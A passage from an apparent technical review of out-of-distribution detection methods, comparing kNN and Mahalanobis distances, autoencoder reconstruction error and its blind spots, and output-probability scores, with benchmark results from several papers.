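$$P(\text{in} \mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(z)}$$

They assume that OOD inputs land only where the training density is low, and are equally likely to land anywhere in that region. A threshold on $r_k$ then makes the same decisions as a threshold on this probability, computed with the estimated density instead of the true one. But real OOD inputs aren't spread evenly. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 excludes from its truck class, and their embeddings probably land among those of CIFAR-10's trucks. Both $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are high there, so a short distance is weak evidence of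 which dataset the image came from.

### Many dimensions and sparse regions

The density estimate gets worse as dimensions are added. Apart from constants, the bound on its error that Sun and colleagues cite is

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}}$$

The first term reflects the size of the ball, which may be too large to describe the density at its centre. The second reflects the noise in counting only $k$ points. The first term is 0.04 for SAGE's two-dimensional MNIST space (with $k=100$ and $n=60{,}000$) and 0.68 for its 16-dimensional CIFAR-10 space. It is 0.99 for the 512-dimensional embeddings that Sun and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, which have 511 free dimensions after normalisation. Halving it for those embeddings would take $2^{511}$ times as much data.

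These figures are too pessimistic if the embeddings lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, which is common in trained networks. Still, the density estimate itself is a poor number to report, because in 511 dimensions a 1% increase in distance lowers it by a factor of about 160.

A related worry is that in many dimensions the nearest and farthest points end up at almost the same distance. Galesso, Argus and Brox (*Far Away in the Deep Space*, 2022) looked for this effect when using kNN distance to find unknown objects in road images, and found that the distances didn't cluster around one value. They then changed the embedding size of two networks that produce 384 numbers per image location by default. Smaller embeddings helped ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, but the vision transformer did best at its default size. The number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't determine whether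 nearest neighbours will work.

A legitimate input can also lie in a low-density region. Suppose a rare disease has 50 training scans and $k$ is 100. At least 50 of the 100 nearest neighbours of any new scan of the disease must then show something else. If the rare scans form their own cluster, the distance to the 100th neighbour spans the gap to the next cluster, and every new case of the disease looks OOD.

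It might seem to help to compare an input's local density with that of its neighbours, as the older local outlier factor anomaly detector does, so that a point in a uniformly sparse region counts as normal. Sun and colleagues found that this detector did worse on CIFAR-10 than plain kNN distance on the same embeddings, with an FPR95 of 40.06% against 11.07%. But their training set was balanced, so there was little for the method to correct.

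### Mahalanobis distance

The main alternative summarises the training embeddings instead of storing them. It computes the mean $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which describes how embeddings vary around their class means. The score is the squared distance to the closest mean, after the whitening described in the previous section:

$$s(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

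As before, a high score means that the input is dissimilar to the training data. The Mahalanobis distance suits embeddings in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution and all classes have the same covariance, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose that sevens with a crossbar cluster around (5, 0), sevens without one cluster around (−5, 0), and the class mean is (0, 0). An embedding at the mean gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the best possible score. Its kNN distance is high, because the nearest training points are about 5 units away.

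In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined how real networks violate these assumptions. They compared two networks on NINCO, a set of OOD images checked to contain no ImageNet classes. SwinV2 was more accurate on ImageNet than a vision transformer (87.1% against 84.5%), but its FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance was also higher (58.2% against 31.3%). SwinV2's embeddings varied in length much more, both within and between classes, than a shared Gaussian would allow. Short embeddings got low distances whether or not the images came from ImageNet. This also explains why the method can miss a plain black image, which activates the network only weakly.

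To fix this, they apply the same normalisation as Sun and colleagues before nearest-neighbour search. This cut SwinV2's FPR95 on NINCO to 31.3%. With SwinV2, the unnormalised distance failed on ten of 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, such as noise and solid colours, while the normalised distance failed on none.

Another variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, to discount variation that all the classes share. According to *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025), it usually improves on the standard version, most of all for pretrained encoders that haven't been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

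### The evidence from 2022

Before 2022, few researchers had tried nearest neighbours for OOD detection in deep classifiers. Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and compared the two distances on five OOD sets. The table gives the FPR95 on each set.

| OOD images | kNN distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Street numbers (SVHN) | 27.97% | 9.24% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 18.50% | 67.73% |
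| Scenes (iSUN) | 24.68% | 6.02% |
| Textures | 26.74% | 23.21% |
| Places (Places365) | 47.84% | 83.50% |
| Average | 29.15% | 37.94% |

The kNN distance did better than Mahalanobis distance on average but worse on three of the five sets. Its average was better because Mahalanobis distance failed to flag most of the images in two sets, while kNN distance had no result that bad.

Both methods improved when the network was trained with supervised contrastive learning, which places images of the same class close together in the latent space and other images farther away. The average FPR95 fell to 11.07% for kNN distance and 16.52% for Mahalanobis distance. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since the contrastive network was trained for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for only 100. When the OOD images came from CIFAR-100, which has images similar to CIFAR-10's,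 FPR95 was still 38.83% for kNN distance and 45.50% for Mahalanobis distance.

The gap was wider on ImageNet. With a contrastively trained ResNet50, the average FPR95 over four OOD sets was 38.47% for kNN distance and 63.24% for Mahalanobis distance.

### Where kNN distance stands now

Later benchmarks have largely reversed that result. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models on five OOD sets. The table gives the average FPR95 over those sets, first for all the models together and then for three of them.

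| Model | kNN | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 44 models | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| ResNet50, contrastive training | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |

Normalised Mahalanobis distance beat kNN distance on all 44 models. The unnormalised version did worse than kNN on only nine, including the contrastive ResNet50, where it failed almost completely. At the opposite extreme, the network in the last row has embeddings that already fit the Gaussian assumptions well, so normalising brings no gain. Müller and Hein write that their method outperforms kNN in every case they considered, but in their CIFAR-100 results it is marginally worse on one ResNet34, with 74.51% against 74.44% for kNN.

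The two papers' results conflict even for similar models. Sun and colleagues found kNN distance well ahead on a ViT-B/16, including on iNaturalist and Textures. Both papers use those two OOD sets, so the choice of test images can't explain the whole conflict. How each network was trained probably explains much of it, given how widely the rows above differ.

kNN distance does no better in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), a much harder benchmark. Its 655 OOD images are mislabelled images from ImageNet's own validation set that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel. The paper applied 21 detectors to 30 classifiers, and kNN distance was never the best. Some form of Mahalanobis distance had the lowest FPR95 for 24 of the 30. But the lowest FPR95 was still 64.4%, and the gaps between the top detectors were often about as large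 as the sampling error, so the results are better evidence of how difficult near OOD images are than of the detectors' exact ranking.

Detectors that work on a network's activations and logits have also improved. One of them, SCALE, rescales the activations before computing a score from the logits. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) re-ran several methods. With a ResNet18, SCALE had a lower average FPR95 than kNN distance, at 48.10% against 66.81% on CIFAR-100 and 21.05% against 31.02% on CIFAR-10. With a DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10, kNN distance had the lower average, at 13.08% against 19.88%.

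All of these benchmarks concern semantic shift. There is less evidence on covariate shift, the subject of SAGE, but it is more favourable to kNN distance. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, used about 20 scores to undo rotation, scaling and shearing. Their program tries many transformations of an input, keeps the version with the lowest OOD score and passes it to the classifier. This works only if an upright image gets a lower score than a rotated copy.

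A distance-based score performed best on all four main datasets, and on MNIST that score was kNN distance. A ResNet50 correctly classified 48.0% of photographs of rotated objects on its own and 48.3% when a logit-based score chose the rotation. It reached 60.7% when the rotation was chosen by a kNN distance that searches only the predicted class.

### Pretrained encoders and language models

Large pretrained encoders can make the choice of distance less important. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) took embeddings from image encoders and from the internal states of language models, without changing the models. They compared two scores on 59 combinations of model and task.

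Mahalanobis distance with a single mean for all the training data needs no labels. ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model on the embeddings and uses it to judge whether a new embedding is locally typical. With BERT, an older language model, ReSCOPED was better at spotting user requests of an unfamiliar kind, while Mahalanobis distance was better at telling film reviews from other text. With larger versions of the newer language model Qwen3 and of the image encoder DINOv3, both methods improved and the gap between them became negligible.

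Barkley and colleagues didn't test kNN distance, but their result suggests that it would do well too, since it is also a local score. This inference doesn't extend to every encoder, as the near-chance results on crystals in MOOD show.

### Choosing k and cleaning the reference set

The best $k$ varies widely, so copying a value from another paper is risky. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which is between 0.08% and 0.4% of each training set. Galesso and colleagues used 3 neighbours out of 100,000 stored embeddings, and their results got worse when they used more.

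Artificial outliers make it possible to choose $k$ without real OOD data. Hassan and colleagues, for example, add Gaussian noise to held-out training images and tune a parameter of their own method to separate the noisy copies from the originals. The same procedure works for $k$. However, if the final test also includes noise as a corruption, the result for noise will be too optimistic.

The contents of the reference set also limit the choice of $k$. If the set includes 20 near-identical copies of a strange image, any $k$ up to 20 gives a distance close to zero for inputs that resemble it. Repeated scans of one patient, consecutive video frames and stored augmentations all create such copies. So $k$ should be larger than the largest batch of unwanted near-copies and smaller than the smallest group of legitimate inputs. Sometimes no value satisfies both conditions, because an error repeated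 20 times can produce the same distances as a rare condition with 20 cases. In that case, it is better to remove duplicates before storing the embeddings.

The basic kNN distance doesn't use labels, so a correctly drawn 7 labelled as a 1 is still a valid neighbour for other 7s, although the wrong label may have distorted the encoder during training. Wrong labels directly affect Mahalanobis distance, which uses class means, and versions of kNN that search one class at a time.

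Images that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a bigger problem. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 of them in the validation set, or 1.3% of its images. If the training set has the same proportion, about 17,000 of its 1.28 million images are of this kind. With $k=1$, each of them gives similar OOD images a small distance score.

### Memory and run time

For ImageNet, a reference set of 1.28 million embeddings with 2,048 numbers each takes about 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The class means and covariance matrix for Mahalanobis distance take about 25 megabytes. SAGE uses small latent spaces, so its 60,000 MNIST embeddings fit in half a megabyte.

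An exact search compares the new embedding with every stored one. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured 10.31 milliseconds per image for the network and search together, compared with 7.04 for the network with a softmax score. They then kept a random 1% of the training embeddings and reduced $k$ by the same factor, from 1,000 to 10. This eliminated the extra time, and with the contrastive network the FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%.

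Such a small sample isn't always enough. Galesso and colleagues score every location in an image separately, and their results were still improving at a million stored embeddings. Random sampling also thins out rare groups. At 1%, a class with 50 training images would keep half an image on average. Galesso and colleagues tried choosing embeddings to cover the space evenly instead, and found little difference once the sample was large enough. Even coverage has a drawback in principle. It tends to keep isolated outliers and thin out dense clusters, so the distance no longer reflects the original density.

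Search structures save time without discarding data. SAGE uses a ball tree, which groups the embeddings into nested balls and skips any ball too far away to contain one of the $k$ nearest. The search is exact, but it saves little time in hundreds of dimensions, where few balls can be ruled out. Approximate search is faster there because it examines only the most promising part of the reference set. If it misses a true neighbour, a farther point takes its place and the score is too high. The threshold should therefore be set using scores from the same approximate search.

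### Privacy

Schreyer and colleagues warn that SAGE may expose sensitive or proprietary details of the training data, because anyone who runs it needs the encoder, the decoder and all the stored embeddings. The decoder is the most obvious risk, since it can turn each stored embedding into an approximate copy of a training input. With two dimensions per image, the copy of a digit probably shows little beyond its general shape. A larger latent space makes the copies more faithful, which could matter for medical scans. Schreyer and colleagues suggest that privacy-preserving versions are possible but don't develop one.

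Keeping the reference set on a server and returning only scores prevents direct access to the embeddings, but the scores can still leak information. With $k=1$, a distance of exactly zero strongly suggests that the submitted record was in the training set. If the score is the mean of 100 distances, one zero changes it by only about 1%, which is much harder to notice. Mahalanobis distance avoids storing individual embeddings, except when a class has only one training example, because the class mean is then that example's embedding.

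## Scoring by reconstruction error

Unlike the kNN distance, the reconstruction error needs no stored training embeddings and no search. For an input $x$ with $n$ values and its copy $\hat{x}$, the score is:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2, \qquad \hat{x}=h(f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the encoder and $h$ is the decoder. A high score means the input is unlike the training data. The threshold should be based on the scores of ordinary inputs that the autoencoder never trained on, because it usually reconstructs its training inputs a little better than new ones.

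The argument for the score depends on the bottleneck, the narrow layer that outputs the embedding. The autoencoder can't fit everything through this layer, so it learns to keep the patterns that ordinary inputs share and should reconstruct inputs with different patterns badly. But the training loss only lowers the error on training inputs, without raising it on any others. For this reason, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, warns against treating the error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

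### Bottleneck size

In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time and used the other nine digits as OOD inputs. They tried ten bottleneck sizes. The table gives the AUROC of the reconstruction error for three of the training digits.

| Bottleneck size | Trained on 0 | Trained on 1 | Trained on 2 |
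|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.810 |
| 16 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.827 |
| 64 | 0.944 | 0.998 | 0.696 |
| 798 | 0.905 | 0.998 | 0.652 |

A bottleneck that is too narrow distorts ordinary digits and raises their errors. One that is too wide lets the autoencoder copy digits it was not trained on, and a bottleneck as large as the input could in principle let it copy anything. The best size was 8 for zeros and 4 for twos, and size made no difference for ones. Finding the best size requires out-of-distribution examples, which a user may not have.

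The choice of training digit affects the results at least as much as size does. A network that can reconstruct only single strokes fails on the loops and curves of other digits, so it flags them all. A network trained on eights can also reconstruct simpler shapes, and its AUROC was only 0.778 at its best size.

### Perfect copies of distant points

Even a narrow bottleneck doesn't guarantee that distant inputs get high errors. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, revisit a proof of this for principal component analysis (PCA), which acts as a simple linear autoencoder. For data centred on zero, the proof has four steps:

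1. PCA finds the $d$ perpendicular directions along which the training data vary most. The matrix $V$ has these directions as its columns, each of length 1, so $V^\top V = I$.
2. It encodes an input, written as a row vector $x$, as $z = xV$ and decodes it as $\hat{x} = zV^\top$.
3. Choose any $d$ numbers $c$ and form the point $a = cV^\top$, which lies in the subspace that the learned directions span.
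4. The copy of $a$ is $aVV^\top = cV^\top VV^\top = cV^\top = a$, so its error is zero.

The proof holds however large $c$ is. We can therefore move $a$ outwards from the edge of the training data, within the subspace, until it is as far as we like from every training point, and its error stays at zero. The same holds for an autoencoder with one linear encoding layer and one linear decoding layer, because at its optimum it learns the same subspace as PCA.

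Suppose the training data lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the embedding has one dimension. The best linear autoencoder then replaces both coordinates of an input with their average.

| Input | Copy | Reconstruction error | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | (10, 10) | 0 | 12.7 |
| (0.5, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The reconstruction error ranks these two inputs in the wrong order because it measures an input's distance from the whole diagonal line rather than from the part where the training data lie.

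### Non-linear autoencoders

Most autoencoders use non-linear units, commonly the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Far enough beyond the training data, these units stop switching on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes show that a simple ReLU autoencoder trained on a diagonal line can also reconstruct distant points on that line perfectly.

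They then trained small autoencoders on three synthetic datasets with two features each: a single cluster of 100 points, two such clusters, and a noisy curve. Each network compressed its input to one number. With ReLU units, the network trained on one cluster reconstructed inputs almost perfectly in a region well outside the data, where the error was lower than in much of the area the cluster covered. The network trained on two clusters also reconstructed inputs well in part of the gap between them.

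Sigmoid units, which level off for very high and very low inputs, largely prevented the extrapolation but not the failure between clusters. A strip of low error still ran through the gap, with errors lower than those of many training points. Sigmoid units also make deep networks harder to train.

For image data, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They laid a grid over the latent space, decoded each grid point into an image and measured how well the autoencoder copied that image. One image, decoded from a point outside the training embeddings, had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. It had some features of the training digits but didn't look like any of them. An autoencoder trained on 0 and 1 had a blind spot where the two classes meet. The image there mixed both digits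 and had an error of 0.022, against a training minimum of 1.61. (With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a mean squared error can't exceed 1, so these figures are presumably sums over pixels. The comparison is unaffected.)

These images were easier to reconstruct than real ones, because the decoder drew them and had already left out any detail it can't reproduce. The experiment therefore shows that blind spots exist, but not that real inputs often fall into them. Bouman and Heskes also found that the blind spots depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and could vanish after one pass through the training data and reappear after the next. Some low-error regions were harmless, such as one containing slanted 1s, which were rare in the training data but valid.

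In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7 and used the remaining digits as OOD inputs. The reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.866, so it still detected most unfamiliar digits. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to nine raised the AUROC to 0.893, which suggests that two dimensions were too few to reconstruct the familiar digits well.

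### Inputs that are easy to copy

An input can also get a low error because it contains little to copy. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) found in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* that an autoencoder trained on MNIST could copy a plain black image, fragments of digits and characters from other alphabets. It failed to copy an image of a shirt, so it had not learned to return every input unchanged.

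*READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) measured an image's simplicity by how far a lossless compression program could shrink it, and compared an autoencoder's errors on CIFAR-10, its training dataset, with its errors on several OOD datasets. Simple images, such as SVHN's street numbers, tended to have lower errors than CIFAR-10's own images. Images about as complex as CIFAR-10's had similar errors, and only more complex images had higher ones. In this experiment, the error appeared to depend more on an image's complexity than on whether its contents were familiar.

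Blurring an image makes it simpler, which can lower its reconstruction error. Suppose an autoencoder copies the coarse shapes in an image perfectly and discards all the fine detail. Its error is then the mean square of the discarded detail. If blurring halves the amplitude of that detail and leaves the coarse shapes alone, the error falls to a quarter, and the blurred image appears more familiar than the original.

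Yamaç and colleagues observed such a reversal. They trained several models on sharp, high-quality photographs and tested whether reconstruction error could identify degraded ones. The strongest blur reduced a variational autoencoder's error to about a ninth of its value on clean images. This model's AUROC averaged 0.133 over seven blur settings, so the blurred image had the lower error in about 87% of clean–blurred pairs. A plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.568, barely better than guessing. Yet both models detected added noise almost perfectly, since noise is fine detail that they can't predict. Good detection of noise is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect blur. This matters for SAGE's results on Gaussian blur and for work on brain MRI scans, both discussed later.

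Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for complexity. Their version of the score compares a classifier's features for an image with those for its copy. It halves the error for images of ordinary complexity and leaves it unchanged for unusually simple or complex ones. This correction reduced the average FPR95 of their full method, which also uses distance to the nearest class, from 37.6% to 33.3%. It can't help with an unfamiliar image of ordinary complexity, because it halves that image's error as it would a training image's.

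### Adding a distance in the latent space

Measuring distance in the latent space is an obvious remedy for extrapolation. In the diagonal example, the training embeddings run from 0 to 1.41 and the embedding of (10, 10) is 14.1, so any latent distance would flag it. Denouden and colleagues summed the reconstruction error and the Mahalanobis distance from the mean training embedding, after dividing each by its standard deviation on held-out digits. They mention an earlier detector that used kNN distance in an autoencoder's latent space, but considered it too slow for many applications.

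At the bottleneck size where the error alone scored best, adding the distance improved the AUROC for eight of the ten training digits. For threes it rose from 0.861 to 0.912. For fives, where the best bottleneck had only two dimensions, it fell from 0.920 to 0.802. The combination also helped at moderate bottleneck sizes, raising the AUROC for twos from 0.827 to 0.938 at size 16. At size 798 it did worse than the error alone on zeros and twos. In that network, the layer before the bottleneck seems to output only 98 values, so the covariance matrix of the 798 embedding values was probably close to singular, which would make the distance unreliable.

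Bouman and Heskes warn that adding latent distances or densities to reconstruction error doesn't always make it reliable. They didn't test a combined detector, but based the warning on where the badly scored images fell in their autoencoders' latent spaces. Some were in narrow gaps between classes, close to the embeddings of ordinary digits.

A short argument shows when an input can get past both scores. For any training input $x_i$ with copy $\hat{x}_i$, the triangle inequality gives

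$$\lVert x-x_i\rVert \le \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert + \lVert \hat{x}-\hat{x}_i\rVert + \lVert \hat{x}_i-x_i\rVert$$

The first term is small if the new input has a low reconstruction error, and the third is small if the autoencoder copies the training input well. If the input is still far from $x_i$, the second term must be large, so the decoder must produce very different outputs for the two embeddings. If the embeddings are close together, this can happen only where the decoder's output changes rapidly. Such places are likely in a two-dimensional latent space, where many kinds of digit have to fit side by side. SAGE uses two dimensions for MNIST, so its kNN distance may not detect a mixture of two neighbouring digits that its decoder copies well.

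### Comparing the error with that of neighbours

A single threshold also assumes that all ordinary inputs are equally hard to copy. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022), in *ARES*, trained an autoencoder on all ten MNIST digits and found that an error of 0.06 was high for a 1 but low for an 8. Their method compares each input's error with the errors of its $k$ nearest training points in the latent space, the set $N_k$:

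$$r(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2-\operatorname*{median}_{x_i\in N_k}\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2$$

If an input has an error of 0.10 and its neighbours have a median error of 0.02, the difference is 0.08, which is suspiciously high. With a median of 0.09, the same error gives a difference of only 0.01. ARES then adds half of the local outlier factor, the local density score mentioned in the previous section. A high total means that the input is dissimilar to the training data.

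The improvement was largest when the ordinary data were varied. With nine MNIST digits as ordinary data and the tenth as OOD, the average AUROC rose from 0.800 for the plain error to 0.933 for ARES. Nearly all of this gain came from scoring density in the latent space, which reached 0.932 alone, compared with 0.820 for the adjusted error alone. On Fashion-MNIST, the adjusted error did slightly worse than the plain error (0.690 against 0.710), and the full method reached 0.725. When the ordinary data were a single digit, the adjusted error did better than the density score (0.972 against 0.916).

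ARES is also sensitive to contaminated training data. When Goodge and colleagues let unfamiliar digits make up 0.5% of the nine-digit training set, the AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.684 with 10 neighbours. With 500 neighbours it was 0.814, because using more neighbours dilutes the contaminating examples, as it does with plain kNN distance.

Mesarcik, Ranguelova and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours*, made a more fundamental change. They compare the input with the decoded embeddings of its $K$ nearest training points instead of with its own copy. If those embeddings are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the score is

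$$s(x)=\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\operatorname{mean}\,|x-h(z_j)|+\frac{1-\alpha}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}|z-z_j|$$

The first part averages the absolute differences over the input's values, and the second is the latent distance. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 balances them. In the diagonal example with $K=1$, the nearest embedding to that of (10, 10) decodes to (1, 1), so the first part is 9. For (0.5, 0.7), it is 0.1. Even without the latent distance, (10, 10) now correctly scores higher than (0.5, 0.7), because the decoder works only from training embeddings and so does not extrapolate.

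Mesarcik and colleagues found that this change alone gave a modest benefit. With one MNIST digit held out as OOD, it raised the average AUROC from 0.778 to 0.822. Adding a second encoder and the latent distance raised it to 0.921. On CIFAR-10, their best configuration reached only 0.560, while a nearest-neighbour distance on a pretrained network's features reached 0.714. Two photographs of aeroplanes can share very few pixel values, so even a valid neighbour is a poor template for the input. The method was also weak at locating defects in textures such as wood and tile. The paper reports the best configuration for each dataset, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

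### Training the error to rise outside the data

The repairs so far leave the autoencoder's blind spots in place and try to work around them. Yoon and colleagues instead changed the training. Their normalised autoencoder turns the reconstruction error $s(x)$ into a probability density:

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-s(x)/T}}{\Omega},\qquad \Omega=\int e^{-s(x)/T}\,dx$$

The constant $T$ sets how quickly the density falls as the error rises, and dividing by $\Omega$ makes the total probability 1. A low error outside the data now uses up probability that the training inputs could have had. The linear autoencoder from the diagonal example doesn't define such a model, because its error is zero along an infinite line, which makes $\Omega$ infinite.

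Computing $\Omega$ directly is impractical, but training needs only its gradient. Each training step lowers the error on real inputs and raises it on samples the model generates. To generate a sample, the model starts at some point and takes many small steps towards lower error, with random noise added to each. If the autoencoder reconstructs some unfamiliar kind of input well, the samples should eventually include inputs of that kind, and training then raises their error.

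The method depends on the samples reaching every blind spot. Short runs that start at training inputs may never reach a distant blind spot, so Yoon and colleagues start from the decoder's outputs, where errors are usually low.

The CMS Collaboration (2025) tested both kinds of autoencoder on simulated particle collisions in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*. The training data were jets (sprays of particles) from top quarks, and the OOD inputs were hypothetical jets that include invisible dark matter. A plain autoencoder's AUROC improved early in training, then fell to about 0.5 as the reconstruction error on top-quark jets reached its minimum. Narrowing the bottleneck from six values to as few as two didn't help.

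The normalised autoencoder was unstable at first because training could keep lowering the loss by raising the error on generated samples, until the errors on real and generated jets both diverged. A modified loss prevented this, but after about 4,000 passes through the data, the AUROC began to fall while the loss stayed near zero. The autoencoder had started to copy inputs outside the training data again, but the average errors on real and generated jets did not show this.

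The Wasserstein distance did rise when the AUROC began to fall. It is the average distance that the generated samples would have to move to match the distribution of the real ones. The CMS Collaboration then used this distance as the training loss. Training became stable, the lowest distance coincided with the best detection, and the AUROC varied by less than 0.02 between random initialisations. The method worked equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it didn't need a bottleneck.

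Computing the Wasserstein distance takes about 90% of the training time per batch, and training can take up to ten times as long as for an ordinary normalised autoencoder. Scoring a new input takes no longer than with the ordinary version. The jets had only eight features each, and estimating the Wasserstein distance requires far more data as the number of dimensions grows. The paper suggests an approximation for high-dimensional data but doesn't test it, so these results are weak evidence that the method would work on images.

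Yamaç and colleagues use a simpler approach that needs no generated samples. They perturb a training input $x$ to get $\tilde{x}$, feed $\tilde{x}$ to the autoencoder and add the following loss, where $\hat{x}$ is now the copy of $\tilde{x}$ and $D$ is a distance:

$$L=D(\hat{x},x)+\max\bigl(0,\;\alpha D(\tilde{x},x)-D(\hat{x},\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

The first term pulls the copy towards the clean input, and the second pushes it away from the perturbed one, with $\alpha$ setting how far. On the photographs, this raised the average AUROC for blur from 0.568 to 0.889. Training had included artificial blur, which is related to the realistic motion blur that made up most of the test blur. But the AUROC also rose from 0.440 to 0.946 for rain and from 0.295 to 0.967 for underwater images, neither of which was in the training. On unfamiliar MNIST digits, the same loss raised the AUROC only from 0.893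 to 0.897. The method guarantees a higher error only near the perturbations sampled during training, and a well-formed digit from another class may be far from all of them.

### Reconstruction with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can replace the autoencoder. It learns to remove noise from training inputs. To score a new input $x$, the detector first mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

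The model then removes the noise, and the score is the difference between its output and $x$. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, limits how much information about the input reaches the model, as a bottleneck does. When it is near 1, almost all of the input survives, and the model can return even an unfamiliar input nearly unchanged. When it is near 0, little survives, and the model generates a new input resembling the training data, which may differ greatly from $x$ even when $x$ is ordinary. The noise level, unlike the size of a bottleneck, can be changed after training, and a detector can average scores over several levels.

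The approach plausibly has an advantage on blurred images, because noise hides fine detail first and a model trained on sharp images should put sharp detail back, which would make its output differ from the blurred input. However, the model learns to remove noise only from familiar inputs, so its behaviour on other inputs is unconstrained, as an autoencoder's is. Each score also takes many passes through the network if the model removes the noise gradually. ReSCOPED, the detector that Barkley and colleagues tested, avoids much of this computation by running a small diffusion model on embeddings.

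### Checks on a trained autoencoder

Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for blind spots before relying on an autoencoder. With a latent space of two dimensions, a grid is enough:

1. Lay a grid over the latent space that extends well beyond the training embeddings.
2. Decode each grid point, run the result through the autoencoder and record its error.
3. Do the same for the decoded training embeddings, which gives a fairer comparison than the errors on real inputs.
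4. Inspect the decoded inputs that have low errors but few training embeddings nearby.

An input with zero error is by definition an output of the decoder, so this search covers every input that is reconstructed perfectly, within the limits of the grid's fineness and extent. A grid is impractical in larger latent spaces, so Bouman and Heskes suggest using gradient descent to look for embeddings with low errors. Someone still has to check the results, since a low-error region may contain valid but rare inputs, like the slanted ones.

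A quick test for easy inputs compares the error on each held-out image with the error on a blurred copy. If the blurred copy has the lower error in more than half of the pairs, the score tends to wrongly rank blurred images as closer to the training data than the originals. Plain black, grey and white images are also worth testing. For tabular data, multiplying the features of ordinary rows by 10 tests for extrapolation. A strong correlation between the error on ordinary images and their compressed file size would suggest that the score mostly measures complexity.

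Users should also compare errors across known classes or groups, since a single threshold may reject many ordinary 8s while accepting almost anything that resembles a 1. Finally, they should repeat all of these checks with several random seeds and on the exact version of the network they will use. The blind spots on MNIST appeared and disappeared between passes through the data, and on the particle jets the plain autoencoder with the lowest training error was nearly useless as a detector.

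## Scoring by output probabilities, from one network or an ensemble

Distance and reconstruction error describe the input. Output probabilities describe the prediction, and any classifier with a softmax layer produces them at no extra cost. The maximum softmax probability depends only on the top class and ignores how the other classes share the rest. Entropy uses the whole list:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

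A high entropy means the input is dissimilar to the training data. The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes are equally likely. The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum probability, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

### Temperature scaling

Trained networks often have confidence well above their accuracy. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

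$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The user keeps the network's weights fixed and picks the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out in-distribution data. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence. The aim is calibration, so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right.

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, but it can change which of two inputs looks less familiar. Suppose two images both have a top logit of 5. For image A, the other nine logits are 0. For image B, one is 2.5 and the other eight are −10. With $T=1$, the confidence is 94% for A and 92% for B. With $T=2$, it is 58% for A and 77% for B, because A has nine small probabilities that all grow. The temperature therefore has to be set before the threshold.

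### Why calibration doesn't carry over

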